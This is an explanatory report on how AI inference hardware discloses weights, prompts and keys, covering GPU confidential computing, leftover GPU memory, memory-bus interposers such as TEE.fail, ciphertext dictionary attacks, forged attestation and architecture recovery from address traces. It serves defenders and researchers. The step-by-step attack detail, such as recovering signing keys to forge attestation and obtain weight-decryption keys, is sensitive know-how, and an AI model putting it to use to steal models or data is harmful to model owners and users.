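# How computing platforms disclose data, and what this means for AI hardware: physical probing, side channels, Trojan software, timing and replay

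## What a machine running an AI model has to keep secret, and from whom

A computing platform is the whole machine that runs a program: processors, memory, the links between them, firmware and system software. Data disclosure happens when someone learns data on that machine without permission to read it. They may read it directly from a wire or a memory chip, or infer it from a side channel, which is a physical or timing effect of the computation that reveals information about the data, such as the current a chip draws or the time a reply takes. Researchers worked out many of these methods in the 1990s on smartcards, small devices whose main secret was a cryptographic key.

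A machine that runs an AI model holds several kinds of secret. The most valuable is usually the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It also holds users' prompts, the model's outputs, and the keys that protect all of these in storage and on the network. Most large-scale inference (running a trained model on inputs) happens on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do many multiplications at once. These accelerators often belong to a cloud company rather than to the model's developer or the user.

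*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes three parties. The model owner wants to hide the weights and the architecture (the order and layout of the mathematical operations) from the other two. The data owner, usually the end user, wants to hide prompts and outputs from the other two. The service provider, which supplies the machines, wants to be able to assure both that it cannot read any of this. Real services often involve more companies. *Security Model*, which describes the AI company Cohere's hosted service, lists an infrastructure provider, a serving layer, a model provider and a service operator, any of which could access a customer's data in a conventional set-up.

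The weights, the prompt and the output all exist unencrypted inside the machine at some point in every request, because ordinary multiplication requires the actual numbers. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted values, avoids this in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

### The path of one request

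When a user sends a question to a chatbot on a server with no special protection, the user's device encrypts the prompt and sends it over the network. The server's main processor decrypts it with a session key held in processor memory, and from then on the prompt is on the server as plaintext. Software splits it into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model works on, and sends these to the GPU over a link called PCIe. When the service started, the processor read the model's weights from disk, decrypted them if the owner had encrypted them, and copied them over the same link into the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the GPU's package. The weights stay there for as long as the service runs.

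For each token of the answer, the GPU's arithmetic units read weights and intermediate results from HBM, compute, and write new intermediate results back. Many of these go into the KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so the GPU doesn't have to recompute them. The cache depends on the prompt and the answer so far, so it must be kept as secret as they are. If the model is too large for one GPU, intermediate results also travel between GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. The answer then returns over PCIe to processor memory, where software turns the tokens into text, encrypts it and sends it.

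Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that the prompt, tokens, KV cache and weights are all plaintext in processor memory and on the links. The hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers' virtual machines), the host operating system, or a person with physical access can read them.

Confidential computing, a set of hardware protections for data in use, changes how data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this happens on NVIDIA's H100 GPU by instrumenting the drivers and reading the company's patents. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets. The GPU cannot read that memory either, so the driver encrypts the data again, with a key it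 shares with the GPU, and puts the result in a staging buffer in unencrypted memory. The GPU fetches it over PCIe, checks it, decrypts it and writes it into a protected region of its own memory. Answers go back the same way. Newer equipment can do without the staging buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe standards under which the PCIe link itself encrypts the traffic, if the processor, the GPU and any switch between them support it.

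Published accounts agree that the H100 controls which code may read HBM but does not encrypt its contents. They conflict on the next generation, Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists HBM encryption as a new Blackwell feature, and Asad and Grunseid describe the data as encrypted in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says both generations leave the weights in plaintext because decrypting at every memory access would add too much overhead. The evidence for encryption is thin. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security properties held and measured only their overhead, and no cloud company offered the Blackwell chip in protected mode when *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared. NVIDIA's release notes state that one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, encrypts traffic to its video memory, but that memory is external to the GPU. It is safer to assume that data in HBM is plaintext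 protected by access control.

Protection for the links between GPUs has improved more clearly. H100s in protected mode had to send traffic to each other through the host, because NVLink was unprotected. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a rack in which 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them form one protected domain.

The machine holds keys along the whole path. On AMD servers, a small separate processor on the chip generates a memory key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. The key never leaves that hardware unencrypted. At start-up, the driver and the H100 agree on a master secret and derive session keys from it for different channels and directions. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of these session keys. Each GPU also has an identity key that NVIDIA burns into fuses during manufacture. A stolen session key exposes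 only one session's traffic, whereas a stolen identity key could let other hardware pass for a genuine GPU.

Training data is not normally on this path, but models memorise some of it, so the weights and outputs can contain it. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) extracted private login keys from the training set of a public language model by exploiting a filter meant to stop the model from repeating its training data. They needed only to send queries and look at the outputs (black-box access). Such leaks come from the functions that surround a model rather than from the physics or timing of the machine, and hardware protection does not prevent them.

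### What a neural network layer computes

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer does simple arithmetic on a list of numbers. To get one output, the layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and bias 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the output is 0. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of outputs, each with its own weights, which makes the whole operation a matrix multiplication. The hardware usually computes each sum by adding one product wᵢxᵢ at a time to a running total, so every total depends on both secret weights and inputs. Someone who can measure something about the totals can use known inputs to test guesses about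 the weights, or use known weights to try to recover the inputs. Image models often use convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights to many patches of the same picture, so a single run exposes the same weight many times.

### How these secrets differ from cryptographic keys

Model weights are much larger than encryption keys. A key for AES, the standard method of encrypting data, is 16 to 32 bytes long. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters fills a terabyte at one byte per parameter. This size protects the weights to some extent. Sending a terabyte through a covert channel (a means of sending information that nobody designed for communication) at a million bits per second takes about three months, while sending a 32-byte key takes a quarter of a millisecond. But an attacker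 who can also copy the encrypted weights from disk needs only the key to read them.

Sometimes only part of a model is secret. *Kraken* (2026), a study of electromagnetic attacks, considers the common case in which a company fine-tunes a public model with a method that changes only a small subset of the weights. An attacker who knows the public model then has far less to recover.

A copy of a model may work as well as the original even if its weights are slightly wrong, unlike a copy of a cipher key, which is nearly useless with a few wrong bits. An attacker can also use the copy to develop inputs that fool the original. How hard a model is to steal therefore depends heavily on how good a copy the thief wants. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, measured how much this matters for attacks that use power draw. They simulated an attacker with noise-free recordings,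 which no real attacker has. This attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover an AES key, but could need more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of even a simple network. For one eight-layer image classifier, 5,000 recordings were enough to make a copy about as accurate as the original.

The input is a secret too. In the textbook attack on a cipher, the attacker knows the messages and looks for the key. Someone attacking a neural network may be looking for either the weights or the input. The owner of a camera that contains somebody else's model can feed it any picture and try to work out the weights. A cloud technician who watches a server running a freely published model already knows the weights and would look for the prompts.

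### Four questions that make a threat model

A threat model states what somebody wants to protect, from whom, and what that attacker can and cannot do. *A Taxonomy of Attacks on Secure Devices* (Rae and Wildman, 2003) describes an older scheme from Abraham and colleagues, whose 1991 analysis of an IBM security product sorted attackers by resources into three classes: clever outsiders with moderately good equipment, knowledgeable insiders, and funded organisations with teams and the best tools. Abraham and colleagues argued that a product should withstand the first two classes but need not withstand the third. That standard is probably too low for the most capable AI models. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic draw on, defines its top two security levels by resistance to state-sponsored groups and even the most capable nation-states.

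*Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) groups attacks on smartcards by technique: touching the chip's internal wires with fine probes, attacking through the normal software interface, eavesdropping on power and radiation, and disturbing the chip until it malfunctions. Probing takes hours or weeks in a laboratory and destroys the chip's package. The other three, once prepared, usually take seconds on another card of the same type. Kömmerling and Kuhn had often seen pay-TV pirates open up one card to learn its design, then use what they learned to build a cheap attack that left other cards intact.

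*Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) sorts attacks by how close the attacker gets, from electrical contact with the inside of the chip to remote use of its normal inputs and outputs, and splits each class into passive and active attacks. It concludes that spending more on better hardware greatly reduces local attacks, but many remote attacks work just as well on expensive hardware as on cheap hardware.

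The threat to an AI server depends mostly on which secret the attacker wants, what access they have, whether they are passive or active, and how many times they can repeat the attack.

An attacker can have four broad kinds of access. An attacker with only network access can send queries and watch replies or traffic. One who can run code on the same machine may be a co-tenant, another customer whose program shares the hardware. One who controls the hypervisor or host operating system could be the cloud operator or an intruder who has taken the operator's place. One with physical access may be a technician, a thief, or the lawful owner of a car or camera with somebody else's model inside. One kind of access does not always include the others, since a technician may be able to touch every cable and still have no password. Rae and Wildman divide physical access further, into approaching a device,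 handling it and opening it. This distinction matters for radiation, which an attacker can sometimes record without touching anything.

A passive attacker watches the machine run as it normally does. An active one changes its inputs, its data or its environment.

It is easy to overlook how much an attacker has to repeat, both in recording enough runs to get one secret and in redoing work for the next machine. PSA Certified (2024), a certification scheme for chips in connected devices, scores the second kind of repetition. It gives points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, number of devices and equipment needed, once for finding an attack and once for repeating it. Suppose an expert disturbs a chip's power supply so that it skips a security check at start-up. If this exposes a key that all chips of the type share, finding the attack scores 11 and repeating it only 2. If the attacker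 has to disturb every chip afresh, repeating it scores 9. The scheme's second level requires resistance to attacks of up to 15 points in total, so a chip has to withstand the shared-key attack but not the one that takes new laboratory work each time.

Six capabilities recur in published attacks. The table gives the usual case for each.

| Capability | What the attacker does | Secrets most at risk | Access | Passive or active | Repetitions |
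|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | Reads data from memory, links or chip wiring | Any plaintext: weights, prompts, keys | Hands on the hardware, or control of system software if memory has no encryption | Mostly passive | One run can be enough |
| Memory addresses | Watches which locations a program reads and writes | Architecture, and inputs that steer the program | Control of system software or hands on the hardware, sometimes code on the same machine | Either | One to many |
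| Power and electromagnetic measurement | Records current or radiation during a run | Keys, weights, inputs, architecture | Hands on the hardware, or close to it | Mostly passive | One to millions |
| Timing | Measures how long operations or replies take | Keys, architecture, facts about prompts and outputs | Network only, or code on the same machine | Either | Usually many |
| Trojan software | Supplies a program that does its stated job on secret data and also leaks it | Whatever the program handles | Code on the same machine, with legitimate access to the secret | Active | One run, if the channel is fast enough |
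| Replay | Presents old data or messages again, or reruns a computation | Keys, memory contents, results of earlier runs | Network, system software or hardware, depending on what the attacker replays | Active | Two or more by definition |

### What the main protections promise

Encryption hides the content of data from anyone without the key, but not how much data there is, when it moves or where it goes. Gu and colleagues timed one kind of encrypted transfer between processor and GPU and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could estimate sizes without decrypting anything. Some memory encryption is also deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value has returned to an earlier state.

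Integrity means that the hardware detects changes to data, but only to the data somebody chose to protect. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left most of the bookkeeping around them unencrypted. A hostile host could not alter a command, but it could change the pointers that mark the next one, and so might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

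Freshness is the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written there. Encryption alone does not provide it, because an old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that when a hypervisor tries to swap in an old page of memory, AMD's server processors rely on a table of which page belongs to which virtual machine, which the hardware checks on every relevant access. The table constrains software but not an interposer, a small circuit board between the memory module and its slot. For messages to the GPU, NVIDIA uses counters that advance with each message, so a resent message fails the check.

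A trusted execution environment (TEE) combines these protections in an area of the machine meant to keep data secret even from the operator. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX do this for whole virtual machines, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the area to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that this protection reduced inference throughput by about 1 to 3% on a well-configured Blackwell server, but by 30 to 40% with standard software that lacked the right settings. A TEE does not guarantee that the program will run, since the operator can always switch the machine off. It reduces side channels without eliminating them, and it does not fix bugs in the program inside. Vendors also exclude many physical attacks from their security guarantees.

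Attestation is a signed report from the hardware identifying the software that was loaded. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software and signs it with a key whose certificate traces back to the manufacturer. A model owner can store the weights in encrypted form and release the decryption key only to a machine whose report matches an approved fingerprint. The report identifies the program but doesn't assess its quality. If the approved program contains a backdoor, as Asad and colleagues note, the hardware will hash and sign it like any other. The scheme also depends on the signing key staying secret. On first-generation SEV-SNP processors, researchers chained firmware flaws to extract the secret from which the signing keys are derived, which let them forge reports.

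## Direct observation of memory, buses and chips

Reading data directly requires access to the machine, but it requires no statistical analysis and often only one run of the program. The methods differ mainly in how deep into the machine the attacker has to go. A program on a shared GPU may find data that an earlier program left behind. Someone who opens the machine with a screwdriver can remove the memory modules or attach a probe to the wires that lead to them. To read data that never leaves a chip's package, the attacker has to open the package.

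### Data left behind by another program

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that on many GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, one program could read data another had left in local memory, a small, fast working area beside each group of arithmetic units. A GPU program, or kernel, usually runs to completion before the next one starts, and each layer of a neural network can be a separate kernel. The affected GPUs did not clear local memory between kernels, so an attacker's kernel could reserve some of it, copy it out before writing to it, and get the previous kernel's data, even if that kernel belonged to another user. The attacker needed only ordinary permission to run programs on the GPU, and the attack kernel could be shorter than ten lines.

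The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 of these working areas with 64 KB each, so one reading gave about 5.5 MB. Over a single query to a language model with 7 billion parameters, 181 MB leaked. That is far less than the whole model, but Sorensen and Khlaaf did not need to leak the weights. They assumed that the victim was running a public model and used the leaked data to identify it, so the attacker could download the weights. The last layer of a language model multiplies a large matrix of weights by a short list of numbers computed from the conversation so far. This list fitted into local memory, where the attacker could read it. The attacker could then repeat the multiplication to get the model's output and follow somebody else's chat with few errors.

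The remedy is for each kernel to overwrite its local memory with zeros before it ends. This is hard because compilers tend to delete writes whose results no later code uses, and the kernels often sit deep inside libraries that users never inspect. A fix from the vendor is more reliable. By February 2024 Apple had confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips, though a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked in a test that January. Qualcomm had patched some devices, Imagination had released a fix for its GPUs, and AMD was still investigating. NVIDIA and Arm reported that their GPUs were not affected. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA hardware, and Sorensen and Khlaaf suspected that NVIDIA had learned from those findings.

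An H100 in confidential mode gives one customer much less opportunity to use this attack against another. According to a 2023 NVIDIA post, the firmware clears the GPU's memory and internal state at start-up and again when a customer's virtual machine shuts down. Each GPU also belongs to only one virtual machine at a time.

### Memory chips after the power goes off

Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge, which takes seconds to fade after the power goes off, and longer if the chips are cold. In a cold-boot attack, someone cuts the power, quickly restarts the machine or moves the memory modules to another one, and reads the data that remains. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack on SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs. The attacker forces a reboot, which removes the protection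 from a range of memory, and then reads the secrets still stored there.

Memory encryption protects well against direct reading of memory. According to *YAVIN* (2026), a design for secure computing inside memory chips, Intel and AMD built full memory encryption to counter cold-boot extraction, bus probing and tampering. The key stays inside the processor, so a stolen module contains only ciphertext.

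In a paper first published in 2021, Johnson and colleagues at Intel wrote that the encryption protects confidentiality only if a physical attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. A thief with a cold memory module sees the ciphertext once, but someone who leaves a probe on a running server can see it repeatedly as the data changes.

### Probes on the memory bus

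The memory bus is the set of wires between the processor and its memory modules. An attacker can insert an interposer on the bus, which passes the signals through while recording equipment copies them. If the data is not encrypted, the attacker can read prompts, keys and weights as they cross the bus.

As Asad and colleagues explain for AMD's server processors, the encryption takes place in the memory controllers, at the edge of the processor. Data in the processor's own caches is plaintext, and everything that leaves for DRAM is ciphertext. The cipher works on blocks of 16 bytes. In the common designs, the hardware computes

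C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where P is the plaintext block, C is the ciphertext, E is AES encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit (exclusive or). T is a number called the tweak, which the hardware derives from the block's physical address. Because of the tweak, a block of zeros at one address looks different from a block of zeros at another. Peng, Li and Zhang, in *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, studied the memory encryption in processors from the Chinese company Hygon and exploited tweaks that repeated, which undoes this benefit.

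Even with a sound tweak, the encryption is deterministic because nothing in the formula changes with time. If a program writes 7, then 9, then 7 again to the same address, the first and third ciphertexts match.

### Why vendors gave up randomised encryption

Intel's memory encryption was stronger on its older consumer processors, where the tweak changed with every write, so the same value at the same address gave a new ciphertext each time. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) credits this for those chips' resistance to the bus attacks described below.

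To decrypt a block, however, the processor needs the version of the tweak it used to encrypt that block, so it needs a counter for each piece of protected memory. The counters must also be protected from tampering, so Intel arranged them in a tree, with the top level stored on the processor chip and the rest in ordinary memory. Johnson and colleagues give two ways to protect more memory. Adding counters on the chip increases the protected memory only in proportion to the number of counters. Adding a level to the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, but it takes up more memory and adds a step when the processor checks data.

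*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that the maximum protected memory grew from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of about 2,000. Each level multiplies the memory the tree can cover by eight, so this growth would require four more levels. Intel instead removed the tree from its server design, which left only a small encryption delay on each memory access, but the hardware could no longer detect physical tampering or old data put back into memory.

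This choice made it practical to protect whole virtual machines, and an AI server needs that much protected memory. The designers deliberately traded security against physical attackers for speed and capacity. *Obelix* (2025), a study of software defences for TEEs, says Intel's later SGX and AMD's SEV use deterministic encryption for the same reason, because storing a fresh random value for every block does not scale to gigabytes.

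Hostile software was the more immediate worry. In a dissertation on Intel's and AMD's TEEs, Wilke found that Intel's SGX and TDX stop other software from reading or writing the ciphertext, while AMD's SEV-SNP stopped only writing. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor on an AMD machine could therefore watch ciphertexts change without touching the hardware. AMD's newer processors offer ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. A customer can require the feature before a virtual machine starts, and the attestation report shows whether it is on. Ciphertext hiding does not stop an interposer, which reads the wires directly.

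### How a dictionary of ciphertexts gives away a key

Suppose a program works through a secret key one bit at a time. For each bit, it writes a block to the same address, all zeros if the bit is 0 and all ones if it is 1. Careful programmers deliberately write code somewhat like this because it takes the same time and touches the same addresses whatever the key is, which protects it against timing attacks. But an observer on the bus might see the ciphertexts A, B, A, A, B. The bits are then either 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 or 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and knowing any one bit reveals which. *Obelix* points out that this style of code, the standard defence against many other side channels, is particularly vulnerable to this kind of observation.

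Software that makes digital signatures usually processes a secret number several bits at a time. Before signing, it fills a small table with multiples of a publicly known starting value. If it processes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries. The attacker knows every value in the table and the order in which the program fills it, so they can record the ciphertexts on the bus and match each one to an entry, from 0 to 15. The program then splits the secret number into four-bit pieces and fetches the table entry for each piece. If the attacker sees the ciphertext for entry 11, that piece is 1011. Recovering a 256-bit number takes 64 such matches.

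In ECDSA, a widely used signature method, the secret number is a random value k that the program chooses afresh for each signature. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can work out the permanent signing key d:

d = (s·k − h) / r  (mod n)

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. An attacker who has the message and the signature lacks only k.

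There are about 2²⁵⁶ possible values of k, too many to list in a dictionary. The attack works because the signing program cuts k into small pieces and uses each piece to select one of a few known values.

### TEE.fail

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University first used this method in WireTap, an attack on Intel servers with DDR4 memory. Intel (2025) describes how the researchers used a passive interposer to build a dictionary from data with few possible values, and confirms that such attacks can reach SGX attestation keys. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that the interposers used in WireTap and in Battering RAM, an attack that also alters memory traffic, cost between $50 and $1,000.

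Servers built for AI increasingly use the faster DDR5. TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by Chuang and colleagues, many of whom worked on the earlier attack, extended that attack to DDR5. They built their interposer and recording set-up for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They trace the earlier estimate of around $170,000 to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues. Defenders had relied on such figures to argue that physical attacks on TEEs were confined to specialist laboratories.

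Chuang and colleagues had equipment that could watch only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight modules, or 16 channels, to enable the protection. They worked out how the processor spreads addresses over the modules, then changed the operating system's kernel to place the data they wanted on the module they were watching. They also forced the processor to fetch data from DRAM instead of its caches, and controlled the protected program's progress to keep it in step with the recording. The attacker therefore needs full control of the host software as well as access to the hardware. A cloud operator has both, as does anyone who buys a suitable server. A technician who can reach the machine but has no password would find the attack much harder.

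Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a single signing operation on an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. Intel issues a certificate for this key, and the machine uses the key to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. With the extracted key, they could sign reports stating that any software they chose was running under SGX or TDX, even though it had no protection.

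They then tried this on real services. In BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, a dishonest operator could extract secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection. In Secret, a blockchain network that keeps the contents of its contracts private, they read a private key other than the attestation key directly from a protected program and used it to get the network's master key, so fixing only Intel's attestation software would not have stopped the attack.

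The AI case involved dstack, software from Phala Network for running programs in TDX virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of two applications that relied on it, a host for programming notebooks and a front end to a language model. Both applications ran with no TEE protection but still passed NVIDIA's confidential computing attestation, using genuine GPU evidence from a different computer.

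On AMD's Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, running inside a protected virtual machine with constant-time signing code. This result is serious but narrower than the one on Intel. Sakurai notes that Intel's SGX and TDX hold the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it. The AMD attack exposed a key belonging to the program in the virtual machine, which doesn't let an attacker impersonate AMD hardware in general.

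Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, but still excludes such physical attacks from what the company promises to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption in existing chips with an update. An optional integrity mode on Intel's newer processors helps against attacks that alter memory, such as Battering RAM, but not against a passive interposer, which leaves memory unchanged.

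The vendors' defence is partly fair, because they published the limitation years earlier and a guarded data centre keeps strangers away from the memory slots. But many customers want a TEE because they do not trust the operator. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the technology as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation fails if the operator can attach an interposer. A forged report also harms people whose own cloud provider is honest, because an attacker can extract the key from a server at home and use it to pose as a trustworthy machine. Some services now also check where a machine is or who owns it.

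Software can reduce the damage by mixing a fresh random value into sensitive data before each write, so that repeated values look different on the bus. This is most realistic for small pieces of code such as signing routines. A general remedy needs new encryption hardware, which Sakurai considers unrealistic to wait for.

### What this yields on a model

A dictionary is of little use against the weights themselves. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, so a 16-byte block holds eight weights and has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Even if an attacker could narrow each weight down to 256 likely values, 2⁶⁴ combinations would remain, and a dictionary of them all would fill about 300 exabytes. Because of the tweak, it would also work at only one address. Recording for longer doesn't help either, because the weights don't change during inference and so produce the same ciphertext every time.

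Intermediate results are more exposed because they change from run to run but are often written to the same addresses. Researchers have inferred a model's weights from the resulting ciphertext patterns when the model ran on the CPU. Large language models normally compute these results on a GPU, where an interposer on the CPU's memory cannot capture them.

Text may be even more exposed. A language model's vocabulary often has around 100,000 tokens, and software represents each one as a number. If a server wrote one token at a time into an otherwise predictable block at a fixed address, a dictionary of 100,000 entries would be enough to read the conversation. This attack is theoretical, and software that groups tokens or moves them around would make it harder.

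In practice, the keys are the main target. An attacker with a stolen Intel attestation key can forge an acceptable report on an unprotected machine, ask the model owner for the key to the encrypted weights, and decrypt the entire model. The attacker also needs a copy of the encrypted weights, but a cloud operator may already store one. A few dozen matches on the bus could therefore be enough to obtain a terabyte of weights. The attacker could also use a forged report to persuade users to send their prompts to an unprotected server.

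### What NVIDIA encrypts, and what it leaves to the package

The table shows what NVIDIA's documents state about three of its products in confidential mode.

| Where the data is | H100 | B200 | RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor's DRAM | Encryption by Intel or AMD, deterministic | Same | Same |
| PCIe link to the processor | Encryption that changes with each message | Same | Same |
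| GPU memory | No encryption; inside the package | None stated; inside the package | Encryption; memory outside the GPU |
| NVLink between GPUs | No encryption | Encryption | Single-GPU mode only |

Encryption on the PCIe link is randomised, unlike that of the processor's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the hardware and driver combine the key with a 96-bit number, the initialisation vector, which changes with every message. Identical messages therefore look different on the wire, and the dictionary method fails. Randomised encryption is easier on a link than in memory because the two ends handle messages in order and can count them, so they don't have to store a separate counter for each of billions of locations. The same number must never be used twice with one key, and transfers fail if the numbers run out before a new key is in place.

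Whether NVLink traffic is encrypted depends on the GPU generation. Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, have a mode in which eight GPUs serve one virtual machine and exchange unencrypted data over NVLink. Someone who could tap those connections would see intermediate results, and possibly weights, in plaintext. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic. Doing so slows inference only slightly, but Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight B200s lost 10 to 13% of its throughput, all because of this encryption.

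NVIDIA relies on the package to protect the GPU memory inside it. Its 2023 post on the H100 describes the HBM as unencrypted and "secure against everyday physical attack tools". The B200 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list encrypted transfers to the processor but don't mention encryption of GPU memory. The RTX PRO 6000, by contrast, encrypts its memory, which is outside the package. This is consistent with NVIDIA encrypting data that leaves the package and trusting the package to protect the rest. NVIDIA does not state whether the RTX PRO 6000's encryption changes with each write. If it doesn't, a probe on the card's memory chips could in principle use the dictionary method too.

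NVIDIA's promises about the whole platform go further than those of its processor suppliers. Nertney and Mandakolathur list among the goals of confidential computing that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code", and they exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks. Yet the GPU depends on Intel or AMD to protect the DDR memory, and both companies exclude interposer attacks such as TEE.fail. For now, customers would do better to go by the processor makers' narrower promises.

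### Opening the package

Inside the H100's package, the GPU and its memory stacks sit side by side on a layer of silicon. Each stack has about a thousand data wires, far finer than those of a memory module, and there is no slot where an attacker could insert an interposer. The attacker would have to open the package without breaking the GPU, then make contact with enough of those wires while the GPU was running. An attacker who succeeded could read weights and prompts in plaintext, without needing a dictionary or an attestation key.

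NVIDIA doesn't say what this would cost. Published accounts of opening chips mostly cover much simpler devices, such as the smartcards that Kömmerling and Kuhn described, and a modern GPU should be considerably harder to open. But HBM is protected only by the difficulty and expense of reaching it, and the estimated cost of probing a memory bus fell from about $170,000 to under $1,000 in five years. A model owner worried about a well-funded state should treat unencrypted HBM as a real risk, even without a public demonstration.

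Chip makers can make the package more resistant to physical attack. In many modern chips the back of the silicon faces upwards, so an attacker can reach the circuits without going through the metal wiring on the front. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026) reports that AMD is building protection for the back into the silicon. The report covers AMD's programmable chips, not the server processors in TEE.fail, and this kind of protection cannot cover memory modules outside the package.

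Banks protect their most important keys with a more thorough version, called a hardware security module. This is a small, sealed computer, often wrapped in a mesh of fine wires, that erases its keys if someone cuts through the mesh. Sealing an AI server this way would be awkward, because each GPU can give off around a kilowatt of heat and technicians have to replace failed parts. A model owner could keep the key to the weights in a separate security module, but the module still has to release that key to a server before the model can run. The owner therefore has to decide which server to trust, and a forged attestation report can mislead them here too.

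## What memory addresses reveal when the contents are encrypted

Memory encryption hides the values a processor stores but not their addresses. An ordinary DRAM module has no key to decrypt addresses, so the processor sends them in plaintext, along with a command to read or write. Someone with a probe on the memory bus can record which 64-byte blocks a program uses, in what order and how often. This record is called an address trace. Someone who controls the hypervisor can collect a coarser trace without touching the hardware, by blocking access to pages of memory (usually 4,096 bytes each) and noting when the protected virtual machine tries to use one. Timing attacks on the processor's cache can narrow this to 64 bytes.

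When a program uses secret data to choose where to look in a table, the addresses it reads can reveal that data. But an ordinary neural network layer reads all its weights in the same order for every input, so its addresses show the layer's size but nothing about the prompt.

### From a trace to a network's structure

The attack on structure goes back to Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018), who studied accelerators that run convolutional networks from encrypted off-chip memory. Their attacker feeds inputs to the accelerator and watches the memory traffic.

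For each layer, the accelerator reads an input and some weights, then writes an output, which the next layer reads. So when it starts to read a region it has recently written, the next layer has begun. An observer can identify the weights because the accelerator never writes to them. If the accelerator reads an output again several layers later, the network has a connection that skips the layers in between.

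The sizes of the regions then limit the layer's dimensions. For square images, and counting in values rather than bytes:

input size = W² × D

output size = V² × K

weights size = F² × D × K

W and V are the widths of the input and output images, and D and K are their numbers of channels (a colour photograph has three). F is the width of the filter, the small set of weights that slides over the image. The widths also have to agree:

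V = (W − F + 2P) / S + 1

Here S is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, and P is the width of the border of zeros around the input. Some layers then shrink their output, which adds a few unknowns.

The third layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, reads 43,264 input values and 884,736 weights and writes 64,896 values. Hua and colleagues found two shapes that fit these counts. The input could be 13 × 13 with 256 channels and a 3 × 3 filter, or 26 × 26 with 64 channels and a 6 × 6 filter that moves two pixels at a time. Both give a 13 × 13 output with 384 channels and need 2,304 multiplications for each output value, so timing the layer would probably not distinguish them. But the 26 × 26 version is possible only if the second layer's output was that size, so the choice for one layer depends on the choice for the other.

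Fitting the layers together left 24 candidates for the whole network: two options for the first layer, two for the second and third together, one for the fourth and six for the fifth. Hua and colleagues trained all 24 and got accuracies from 46.5% to 58.8%, compared with 57.3% for the real AlexNet. A thief who only wants a good design could take the best candidate without knowing which was the original. SqueezeNet, a smaller but more intricate network, had 329 possible combinations, but only nine remained once the researchers assumed that its repeated modules all had the same shape. Training these nine for three passes through the data, instead of about 70, was enough to identify the unpromising ones.

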